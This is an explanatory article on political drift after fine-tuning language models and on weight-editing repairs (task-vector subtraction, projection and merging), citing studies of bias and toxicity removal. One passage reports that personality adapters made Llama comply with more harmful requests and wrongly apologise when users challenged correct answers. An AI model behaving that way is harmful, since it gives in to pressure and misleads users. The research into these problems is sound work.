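# Removing unwanted political drift from a fine-tuned language model by subtracting or merging weights

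## How training a model on one political issue moves its other views

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training on a very large body of text, then usually train the model further to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that changes the weights again, using examples picked for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to some of the weight matrices, called a LoRA adapter. It replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where the two thin matrices B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. In *PoliTune*,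 Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used LoRA to give two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, a general left or right lean.

Often the aim is narrower than that. An advocacy group might want an assistant that defends its position on gun ownership and answers everything else as before. In that case gun ownership is the target issue, and the position the training should instil is the target stance. The original model is the model as it was just before the political fine-tuning, usually one that already follows instructions. The difficulty is off-target drift, meaning change in the model's positions on political issues that the fine-tuning was not about. ("Position" here means only the lean of the answers a model gives.)

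After training, an engineer can try to remove political drift by editing the model's weights directly. One method estimates the part of the weight change that carries a general ideology and subtracts some of it. Another projects that part out exactly, and a third averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Whether any of these methods could keep the target stance and undo the other shifts in the model's views depends on how large the drift is, what causes it, and how much of it people should want to undo.

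### The economics experiments

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) measured the drift in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They prepared three sets of answers to 200 economics questions, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced, all in dry academic prose. On the question of what determines the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer focuses on the efficiency costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning answer focuses on how concentrated capital income is at the top. They used keyword filters and a manual review to keep out other topics, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 separately on each set.

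Drift was measured by asking each model open questions in ten other areas, including criminal justice, the environment, health, education and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 itself scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score before, so a negative number means a move to the right. Across the ten areas, fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers produced a mean shift of -0.19, and fine-tuning on left-leaning ones produced a mean shift of +0.17.

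On 25 economics questions held back from training, the right-trained model moved by -0.23 and the left-trained model by +0.26. The drift on other issues was about four fifths as large as this intended change in one case and about two thirds in the other. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ and 25 questions leave wide error margins. But on criminal justice, the right-trained model moved by -0.32, further than it did on economics. Scores on a control set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely moved, so fine-tuning probably doesn't just push every score in one direction.

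Averages also obscure a minority of extreme answers. Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", twenty times each. A judge labelled 28% of the right-trained model's answers extreme, compared with 1% of the left-trained model's and none of the original model's.

Training on the balanced answers, which were meant as a control, also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by 0.11 on criminal justice, 0.10 on the environment and about 0.05 on average across the ten areas. Some of the rightward drift must come from something other than right-leaning argument, perhaps the subject of economics or the academic tone. Tone seems to account for much of this drift, because the balanced answers had almost no effect once they were rewritten in an assistant's usual chatty style. Measured against the balanced model, the two drifts are roughly -0.14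 and +0.22. A repair that removes only ideology could leave behind any drift caused by the subject and tone.

The training data doesn't have to argue about politics. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant focused on diversity and inclusion, produced a mean shift of +0.15, about 90% of the left-leaning economics effect. Sets of 62 practical business and finance answers produced shifts of -0.14 and +0.13. Another pair of datasets contained answers to 100 questions about music, one set from a conservative, working-class country fan and the other from a progressive listener who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. The country fan's answers moved GPT-4.1 by about -0.3 on criminal justice, the environment and education. Results were more mixed for a persona with weaker political associations. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish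 classical music lover moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment.

Graham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model infers a kind of person from the examples and then answers everything else as that person would. They also tested GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, by putting five of the training examples in its prompt with an instruction to keep the same perspective on all topics. With right-leaning examples, the economics answers moved by -0.21, nearly as far as under fine-tuning, while the other ten areas moved by only about -0.01 on average. This suggests that the coupling is not inevitable, since GPT-4.1 can give right-leaning answers on economics without most of the shift in other areas. With left-leaning examples, the two moved together, by +0.17 on economics and about +0.15 elsewhere.

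Using a model to judge its own fine-tuned copies is an obvious weakness, and two checks avoided it. In the first, the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The right-trained model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-trained one 84%. The second check used OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The score is how closely a model's answers match those of Democrats, minus how closely they match those of Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 scored +0.047, the right-trained model +0.008 and the left-trained model +0.072. These shifts are in the same direction as the judge's scores, though the scales are not comparable. The effect also varied by topic. On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained model scored +0.21 and the right-trained one -0.03, but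 on trust in science they were only 0.01 apart.

These results are for GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI does not release, so outside researchers cannot subtract anything from them. The replication on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight Google model that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, is more relevant to weight repairs. Gemma drifted much less, by -0.04 after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 after left-leaning ones, where negative scores mean a shift to the right. Balanced answers moved it by -0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the judge's scores give no evidence that right-leaning content caused the rightward drift. On the forced-choice test, however, right-leaning training had the larger effect, lowering the share of left-coded choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5 after balanced training.

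The drift in a model like this is small, so testing a repair takes enough questions to tell a real reduction from noise. A stronger adapter makes the drift larger and slightly easier to measure. Raising the adapter's rank (the inner dimension of B and A) from 32 to 64 moved the right-leaning drift from -0.020 to -0.039 and the left-leaning drift from +0.060 to +0.087.

### Earlier and less tidy results

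Chen, He and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the effect in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. Their dataset, IdeoINST, holds about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from a single topic, after filtering out questions that touched the other five. GPT-4 then labelled each of the models' responses as left (-1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

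Training a model on one political issue can shift its views on some other issues while leaving others almost unchanged. After right-leaning training on crime and guns, Llama-2-7B's score on that topic rose from -0.06 to +0.86. Its score on the economy and inequality rose by about as much, from -0.66 to +0.27, and its score on gender and sexuality rose from -0.78 to -0.35. Its scores on immigration and science barely changed. In a separate test, training on just 100 answers about gender and sexuality clearly shifted the scores on the economy and on race.

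The prompt probably enlarged the scores by asking for a response with a distinct political leaning. Still, the basic finding has held up. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same coupling in four newer open-weight models and attributed it to "general political neurons" that affect many topics at once.

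A fine-tuned model can drift to the right on some issues and to the left on others. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one with teams from the American South and the other with teams from coastal states. Each dataset had just under 100 examples. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. However, on nine political questions answered on a scale from 0 to 9, both models moved away from the original in much the same way. Both expressed more support for the Second Amendment, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one.

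Terry offers two explanations. The models may have learned to give opinions where the original declined to give any, or they may simply have become less coherent. For example, when asked to explain a score on abortion, the coastal model produced a sentence about taco ingredients. Graham and colleagues accurately cite the experiment as a case of narrow training shifting political beliefs, but it doesn't support the idea of a single ideological direction. Subtracting such a direction would be unlikely to help a model that had drifted in this way.

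### Which changes are unwanted

Spillover between topics can be desirable. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on survey answers about one topic brought it closer to human answers on nearly all the others, as its developers intended. Even when the aim is to train one stance on one issue, some changes in the model's other views may reasonably follow from that stance.

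The political scientist Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Some constraint is logical, because nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance at once. Much more of it is social. People receive opinions in packages and learn which ones go together, often without learning why. The packages also change over time. The American temperance movement had important allies on the urban left some eighty years before Converse wrote, but by his day it seemed a natural ally of the small-town right.

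Language models have also learned which political views tend to go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 American adults about 64 statements. Agreement that government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, although neither claim bears on the other. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the answer to another. The correlations in its predictions followed the human ones closely (r = 0.77) but exaggerated them, with many near -1 or +1. GPT-4o, at least, had learned to link issues more strongly than people do. This does not prove where drift comes from, because predicting other people's attitudes is a different task from answering the questions directly.

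A developer might train a model to oppose new limits on gun ownership and find that its answers have also moved against background checks on gun buyers and in favour of lower income taxes.

The change on background checks follows partly from the target stance, and how much of it follows depends on the reasons given in the training data. If the reason is that the state has no business deciding who may own a gun, it contradicts support for background checks, which exist to turn some buyers away. If the reason is that law-abiding adults have a right to own guns, it is compatible with a check that screens out violent offenders. In the first case, restoring the model's original answer on background checks might leave it with contradictory positions.

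A view about who may own a gun doesn't determine what the income tax rate should be. The two views are correlated only because the same people in the United States tend to hold both. Of the two changes, only the shift in the model's view on income tax is clearly unwanted.

A workable test is whether someone could hold the target stance, for the reasons given in the training data, and still give the original model's answer to the other question without contradiction. Someone plainly could when the other question is about income tax.

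Support for gun rights does not imply support for low taxes without a further premise, such as a belief in limited government. Someone who holds that belief might see both positions as following from it, and Converse observed that people at home in a belief system experience its parts as following from one another. If the training answers repeatedly rely on limited government as a premise, a shift in the model's view on taxes is a reasonable generalisation from the data, though still not one the developer wanted. The case would be much easier to judge if the training answers used only narrow arguments specific to guns.

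It makes sense to count changes as drift only on issues that are merely correlated with the trained issue, and to report changes on issues it partly implies separately. In the OpinionsQA results, training on economics moved answers about guns, which counts as drift because views on the two issues are merely correlated.

### Measuring a repair

Two fractions describe what a repair does. For any issue i, let O(i), F(i) and R(i) be the scores of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, and let t be the target issue. Retention is the fraction of the trained change on the target issue that survives:

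retention = (R(t) − O(t)) / (F(t) − O(t))

Residual drift is the fraction of the off-target drift that remains, summed over the merely correlated issues j:

residual drift = Σ |R(j) − O(j)| / Σ |F(j) − O(j)|

Taking absolute values stops a move to the left on one issue from cancelling a move to the right on another. It also stops random variation in the answers from cancelling out, so even a perfect repair would score a little above zero.

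This example uses the scores that Chen and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B before and after right-leaning training on crime and guns, and adds a hypothetical repair.

| Issue | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns (target) | −0.06 | +0.86 | +0.63 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.35 | −0.67 |

Training moved the target score by 0.92, and 0.69 of that shift remains after the hypothetical repair, so retention is 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75. Training also caused drift of 0.93 and 0.43 on the other two issues, a total of 1.36. After the repair, 0.23 + 0.11 = 0.34 of that drift remains, so residual drift is 0.34 / 1.36 = 0.25.

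Retention and residual drift both equal 1 if nothing is done and 0 if the original model is restored. A repair that weakened the whole fine-tuning would shrink every change by the same proportion and leave the two fractions equal, so the gap between them is what matters. A successful repair would keep retention near 1, bring residual drift near 0, and leave the answers on partly implied issues consistent with the target stance.

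A repair should also leave the model's general abilities intact. Graham and colleagues' politically trained versions of GPT-4.1 stayed within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a repair that lowered the score by much more than that would do damage the fine-tuning had not. Changes to the training itself, such as mixing in ordinary assistant data, can reduce drift, but they come too late for a model that is already trained. No published experiment has applied subtraction, projection or merging to a politically fine-tuned model and measured both retention and residual drift, so the evidence for these repairs comes from similar problems, such as social bias, toxic language and the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training.

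## Task vectors, and what subtracting one does

Subtraction, projection and merging all start from the same quantity, the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called it a task vector. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, written out as one long list of numbers, and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is then

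τ = θ₁ − θ₀

where the subtraction runs weight by weight. If training moved a particular weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With a LoRA adapter there is nothing to subtract, because BA already is the change to the matrix W. (Reversing an adapter means flipping the sign of B or of A. Flipping both changes nothing.)

An engineer can add any multiple of the task vector to a model with weights θ:

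θ_new = θ + βτ

Here β is the strength, which Ilharco and colleagues chose by trying values on held-out data. Adding τ to the original model at β = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" studies three operations on task vectors, including addition and negation. Addition puts several skills into one model. The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuned separately on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Adding the vectors for two tasks kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Negation subtracts a task's vector from the original model, which makes the model worse at that task.

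Analogy combines three vectors to approximate a fourth. To judge whether Yelp reviews are positive without labelled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector trained on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. In T5-small, a small text model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. In the largest model, accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%. Subtracting one vector from another cancels what they have in common, which is also a way to build an ideology vector.

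Task vector arithmetic depends on the models sharing the same starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering a network's internal units doesn't change what it computes, so weights in the same position can do unrelated jobs in two separately trained models. Models fine-tuned from the same weights keep their units in the same order. An ideology vector made from a Gemma model therefore can't repair a Llama model.

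### Negation and its controls

Ilharco and colleagues used negation to make GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of its generated texts that were toxic from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and its share fell from 4.8% to 0.8% of 1,000 texts. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia text.

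A random vector of the same size left toxic output at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4, so the direction of the change matters. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments, eliminated toxic output by ruining the model, whose perplexity rose above ten billion. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments gave 1.8% toxic output and a perplexity of 17.2, both worse than with negation.

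Negation was selective in CLIP too. In the largest version, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on the control, a general object-recognition test called ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Using a random vector instead also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. Most of the loss on ImageNet therefore seems to come from moving the weights that far, regardless of direction.

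These tasks were easy to separate, though. Their task vectors were close to perpendicular, and the most similar tasks, such as three that involve reading digits, overlapped most. For a language model, gun ownership and income tax probably have more in common than car models and satellite photographs do. Subtracting the task vector for one would leave the model's behaviour on the other unchanged only if the model had enough weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes behaviour only on its own task's inputs.

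### How strength affects selectivity

Stronger negation does more damage to other abilities, and the damage grows faster than the benefit. Park and Cho (2026) measured this in CLIP and similar models in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*. In their main method, they recorded how fine-tuning one model changed the match between images and labels. Then, instead of simply subtracting weights, they calculated an edit to another model's last layer that would produce the opposite change.

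At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 23.0 points, and on the two control tests, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by 1.0 and 1.7 points. At full strength, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Doubling the strength therefore removed another 12.2 points from the unwanted task but also 3.5 more from CIFAR-100, a much worse ratio than at half strength. Beyond full strength, scores on the unwanted task and the controls fell together, so the edit was no longer selective and degraded the model as a whole. Close to complete erasure, removing the last eight points from the unwanted task lowered accuracy on the control by 25 points.

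Park and Cho also ran plain weight negation at full strength, using each model's own task vector. This lowered performance on the unwanted task by 30.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by only about 1.5 points. But it also lowered performance on CIFAR-100 by 13.4 points, which testing on ImageNet alone would not have shown.

The exact limits apply to image classifiers, and subtracting a political vector from a language model could begin to harm unrelated abilities at a lower or higher strength. It would still be sensible to start well below full strength and check several of those abilities.

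### Why the political task vector is the wrong one to subtract

The simplest idea is to negate the political task vector itself, but that can't work as a repair. The fine-tuned model's weights are θ₀ + τ. Subtracting the task vector from them at strength β leaves

θ₀ + τ − βτ = θ₀ + (1 − β)τ

At β = 1 the result is exactly the original model, so subtraction has removed the target stance as well as the off-target drift. At β = 0.5 the weights are halfway between the two models, which is equivalent to merging them in equal shares. Above 1, the weights move past the original in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, and a model trained to oppose limits on gun ownership might begin to favour them. Ilharco and colleagues went past the original deliberately because they wanted a model less toxic than the original.

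Removing the political drift requires a second vector, v, that contains the drift and as little as possible of the target stance. The repaired weights are then θ₀ + τ − βv. In the gun example, subtracting v should restore the original answers on income tax without changing the new answers on gun ownership. If v also contains some of the weight change that shifted the model's stance on guns, subtracting it will weaken that stance too.

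Studies of social bias come closer to this, because their vectors come from separate training data. Researchers train a copy of a model on stereotyped text, then subtract the resulting change in weights from a model whose general abilities, such as grammar and reading comprehension, they want to keep. None of these researchers had to protect a newly trained opinion closely related to the bias they were removing.

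### Subtracting social bias

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes training LoRA adapters on about 15,000 sentences, which included stereotypes from a research dataset and hateful or sexually explicit online comments. The researchers subtracted the adapters from Llama-2-7B and from three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. Their main test, CrowS-Pairs, matches stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped versions and measures how often a model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 0.5.

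At a strength of 0.6, Llama's bias score fell from 0.667 to 0.588, almost halfway to 0.5. Its accuracy on trivia questions barely changed, and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell by about two points. At full strength, the bias score fell by about 18% instead of 12%, but accuracy on each kind of question fell by another four to five points.

Subtraction also reduced bias in categories that the stereotype dataset did not cover. Llama's score for nationality fell from 0.597 to 0.500 and its score for age from 0.747 to 0.681, although the disability score rose in one OPT model. This generalization is promising for political drift, since a vector estimated from some issues would have to work on others. It is also a risk, because the method does not prevent subtraction from changing the model's behavior on the target issue.

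Dige and colleagues include one overtly political prompt. Given the opening words "Socialism is a political, social, and", the original Llama called socialism a "100% evil ideology". After the subtraction, the model gave a textbook definition based on ownership of the means of production. The experiment did not measure positions on any political issue.

An edited model can also seem less biased because its output no longer relates to the prompt. One prompt began a sentence about what followers of Christian Identity, a racist religious movement, believe about white people, and the edited model continued it with a passage about Ford pickup trucks. A test that only scores answers on a left-right political scale might count that as a move to the centre.

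In *Bias Vector*, Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024) applied the same method to BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, older models that predict missing words. Scores on SEAT, a test of stereotyped associations, improved by 0.177 on average. They also made separate vectors for race, gender, religion and profession, but some of these made ALBERT's scores worse, so a narrower vector is not necessarily safer. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, fell by about 3%, but the score on CoLA, the GLUE test of whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, fell by more than half.

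### Thirteen models and seven ways to merge

Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, tried the approach on 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They made a "bias-inverted" model by subtracting the bias vector from the original at full strength, then merged this with the original using seven algorithms. If b is the bias vector and the inverted model gets a share α of a plain average, the result is

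(1 − α)θ₀ + α(θ₀ − b) = θ₀ − αb

Plain averaging in this study is therefore subtraction at strength α, apart from a rescaling of the inverted model's weights. The main experiments used shares from 0.1 to 0.5.

Plain averaging reduced bias modestly and did little damage. SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line, reduced bias further but did more damage. Shirafuji and colleagues recommend SLERP with a share of 0.2 to 0.3 as the best compromise. Four of the other algorithms lowered the average score on SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tests, by more than 10%. One of them was TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative changes before merging. The table gives average scores across the models on three of the SuperGLUE tests.

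| Method | Share of inverted model | Reading (ReCoRD) | Cause and effect (COPA) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.683 |
| Plain averaging | 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.777 | 0.688 |
| Plain averaging | 0.5 | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| SLERP | 0.1 | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.686 |
| SLERP | 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| TIES | 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.570 | 0.511 |
| TIES | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.570 | 0.511 |

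The TIES scores are the same at both shares, so changing the share apparently had no effect. The experiments used the merging toolkit's default settings, which may explain some of the damage, so the results are only weak evidence against TIES itself. They are good evidence that an unsuitable merge can wreck a model.

TIES and two of the other damaging algorithms also over-corrected in some cases, producing models that favoured anti-stereotypical answers. Reducing toxicity doesn't carry this risk, because less is always better, but subtracting political drift can turn an unwanted move to the right into one to the left. The formula for residual drift uses absolute values, so it would include that leftward move too.

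In the smallest GPT-2 model, there was very little room to reduce bias without harming performance. In a preliminary experiment, removing nearly all the measured bias took a strength of about 5. At a strength of 1, the model's CoLA score had already fallen from 0.449 to 0.050. Its average GLUE score fell less, from 0.760 to 0.702.

The method also had little effect on one model. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.23 on BBQ, a question-answering test where 0 means no bias, whichever algorithm Shirafuji and colleagues used. Its SuperGLUE score hardly changed either, so the bias vector may have been too small to matter, or the merge may have gone wrong. Dige and colleagues had clearly reduced bias in the same model using different training data and LoRA adapters. A failure to remove political drift could likewise be due to a badly made vector, even if a better one would work.

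### Side effects on other groups and traits

Editing a model's behaviour towards one group can change how it treats another. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to detect hate speech, using posts labelled by gender and race. They also made a task vector from each group's posts and added some of these vectors, one at a time, to the detector trained on all the groups.

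Adding the vector for men narrowed the average gap between gender groups in how often the detector flagged posts. Adding the vector for Native Americans widened the racial gaps, even though accuracy stayed about the same. Adding the vector for women improved accuracy on posts about trans women but tended to worsen the fairness scores for men. The experiments added vectors to a yes-or-no classifier, so we can't use them to predict what subtraction would do to a chatbot's opinions. They do show that an edit can change how a model treats groups the edit wasn't aimed at, even when accuracy holds steady.

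Edits that leave the weights unchanged have a similar problem, in that reducing one bias can make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) examines this for edits to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and to its output scores.

Personality is a closer comparison to political ideology, because both can affect answers on many subjects and shift in either direction. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim subtracted a pre-trained model's weights from those of copies fine-tuned on personality traits, then merged the resulting vectors to adjust a model's personality. *Persona Cartography* (2026) used LoRA adapters to adjust personality in chat models. Researchers trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

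Scaling an adapter changed the strength of its trait, and multiplying it by −1 reversed the effect. When the researchers added an extraversion adapter to one that lowered conscientiousness, both traits moved about as far as they had with each adapter alone. They also tested Gemma-3-27B on impossible puzzles, which tend to make its answers increasingly frustrated. Subtracting the adapter that raised neuroticism had a similar effect to adding the one trained to lower it. This is good evidence that subtraction can shift a broad disposition in a fairly modern chat model, though the experiments didn't test political positions.

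The adapters still worked after the researchers blended the weights of Llama's base and instruction-trained versions, even when the blend was only a quarter of the way from base to instruction-trained. An ideology vector would need to transfer in a similar way if an engineer estimated it from the original model and then subtracted it from the fine-tuned one. It is not known whether an adapter would work as cleanly on a model fine-tuned to have a very different persona.

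The traits were not fully independent, and changing them also affected other behaviour. Lowering agreeableness, for example, made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Even a control adapter, trained with instructions not to vary any of the five traits, made Llama wrongly apologise more often when a user challenged a correct answer. The increase was almost as large as with the adapter for higher agreeableness.

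Graham and colleagues saw something similar when training GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers moved it to the right. If an engineer trains a copy of a model on ideological text and subtracts the original weights from the copy's, the resulting vector will probably contain side effects of the training format as well as the ideology.

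## Estimating the part of a weight change that carries ideology

An ideology vector, v, is a change to the weights that moves a model left or right on many issues at once. Like the task vector τ, it has one entry per weight. Adding more of it to the original model should move the model's answers on taxes, policing, schools and the environment further right together, and subtracting it should move them left. A good ideology vector would change little else and would not affect the target stance.

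Suppose the task vector is a sum of four parts:

τ = s + p + c + n

Here s is the part of the weight change that teaches the target stance, p shifts the model's general ideology, c contains the side effects of the training data's subject, tone and format, and n is random variation between training runs. The ideology vector is an estimate of p. A real weight change may not split this neatly, and an engineer can't recover the parts from a single task vector, because many different splits give the same sum. They need more information, usually from training more copies of the original model on other data.

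### Training on broad partisan text

The simplest estimate comes from fine-tuning one copy on right-leaning text about many issues. If its weights are θ_R, then

v = θ_R − θ₀

This needs only a collection of partisan speeches, columns or posts, with the target issue removed. Dige and colleagues made their social-bias vector the same way, from stereotyped and hateful sentences.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on left-wing material made a model more left-leaning and more libertarian on political tests, while two models trained on right-wing material became more right-leaning and more authoritarian. Economic and social positions moved together, so a vector taken from these weight changes would mix the two.

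It would also contain c and n, because nothing in the formula removes them. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, showed how much this can matter for toxicity. Subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Llama-2-7B lowered its score on ToxiGen, a test of hateful text, only from 79.1 to 73.1, and its average score on four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 31.5.

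They then compared the toxicity vector with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, trained on physics texts, general instructions and other material unrelated to toxicity. In each weight matrix, they looked for directions that the toxicity vector shared with the others, and removed them. They counted two directions as shared if the squared cosine of the angle between them was above 0.85, an angle of less than about 23 degrees. Subtracting the rest of the toxicity vector lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1, and average ability fell only to 34.2.

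An engineer could clean a partisan vector in the same way, but the filter removes whatever the vector shares with the comparison models. If those models were also trained on right-leaning text, it would remove the ideology and keep everything else. The comparison models should therefore be non-political, and preferably trained on text in a similar format. Using several helps, since Damirchi and colleagues saw the worst loss of ability when they compared against only two.

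### Contrasting left and right answers

A better-controlled estimate uses two copies trained on the same questions, one with right-leaning answers and the other with left-leaning ones:

v = ½(θ_R − θ_L)

If the ideological changes in the right-leaning and left-leaning copies are mirror images, p and −p, the task vectors are p + c + n_R and −p + c + n_L. Here c is the side effects of subject and tone, which both copies share, and n_R and n_L are the remaining changes in each copy. Half the difference between the two vectors is p + ½(n_R − n_L), because subtracting one from the other cancels c.

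The non-political changes cancel only if the two sets of answers match in everything but politics. If the right-leaning answers are longer or angrier, v will also encode length or anger. Someone therefore has to write each answer twice and keep the style constant, which takes more work than collecting partisan text.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, used this kind of cancellation on models that control robots. They wanted to isolate the weight change that adapts a robot to new conditions, such as a different camera position, from the change that teaches it a task. They trained one copy of a model on a single demonstration of a task in the new conditions and another copy on the same task in the old conditions, then subtracted the second weight change from the first. The task corresponds to the subject of a political dataset, and the camera position to its slant.

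The task accounted for most of each weight change, so without the subtraction it would have obscured the part Kang and colleagues wanted. They warn that plain subtraction can also amplify noise and carry over quirks of the second copy. Before subtracting, they removed directions in the second copy's weight change that barely aligned with the first copy's.

Another version skips the fine-tuning and takes less compute. A gradient gives the small change to each weight that would most increase the probability of a particular answer, so it is already a direction in weight space. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that this gradient also reflects the answer's wording and topic. The method therefore takes many prompts, each with one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't, and averages the contrasts between their gradients after scaling each contrast to the same length. With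 left and right answers, this would estimate an ideology vector from a few hundred gradients. But a gradient only describes the first small step of training, and a full fine-tune may move the weights in a different direction.

### Contrasting slanted and balanced answers

Another option is to subtract a copy trained on balanced answers, with weights θ_B, from the right-leaning copy:

v = θ_R − θ_B

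This suits cases where left and right training don't have opposite effects, because it uses only the side the model drifted towards. But it relies on the balanced answers being neutral, and the balanced economics answers that Graham and colleagues used as a control moved both of their models to the right.

Their average scores outside economics give a rough idea of how the estimates would compare. The table relies on the approximation that shifts in score add up the way weights do. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

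| Estimate of the rightward shift | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning training alone | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Half of right minus left | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Right minus balanced | −0.14 | +0.02 |

For Gemma, the contrast with balanced answers has the wrong sign. Subtracting this vector from a model that had drifted right could push it slightly further right. The forced-choice test gave the expected sign, so the +0.02 may be partly noise in the judge's scores. Either way, the left-right contrast doesn't depend on finding a neutral midpoint.

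Slanted answers also take a side, which balanced answers avoid, so the weight difference between copies trained on the two kinds of answer includes a general willingness to give opinions. Subtracting that difference could make a model evasive about gun ownership when the developer wanted it to defend a position. This willingness cancels out in the left-right contrast because both copies learn to take sides.

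The left-right contrast is also less noisy. If each run adds independent noise of typical size σ, the noise in ½(θ_R − θ_L) is about 0.7σ, compared with 1.4σ in θ_R − θ_B. If left and right are mirror images, the ideological part is the same size in both, so the left-right contrast has twice the signal-to-noise ratio for the same number of training runs.

### Combining many issues and leaving out the target

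A contrast based on one issue still contains whatever is specific to that issue. Training on economics teaches a model things about taxes as well as a general lean. To reduce this, an engineer can repeat the contrast on several issues and average the results, leaving out the target issue t:

v = (1/k) Σ dⱼ, over k issues j ≠ t, where dⱼ = ½(θ_R,ⱼ − θ_L,ⱼ)

If the issue-specific parts are unrelated, averaging over five issues shrinks them to about 45% of their size and averaging over sixteen shrinks them to 25%, while the ideological part they share stays the same size. This method takes two training runs per issue. Averaging ordinary right-leaning task vectors would halve the number of runs, but side effects common to all of them would remain in the average.

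Kang and colleagues offer some support for treating weight changes as sums in this way. They trained robot models on every combination of four tasks and four sets of conditions. They then estimated each weight change by adding the average change for its task to the average for its set of conditions and subtracting the overall average. These estimates matched the actual changes better than either average alone. The test was fairly easy, since the averages included the changes being estimated.

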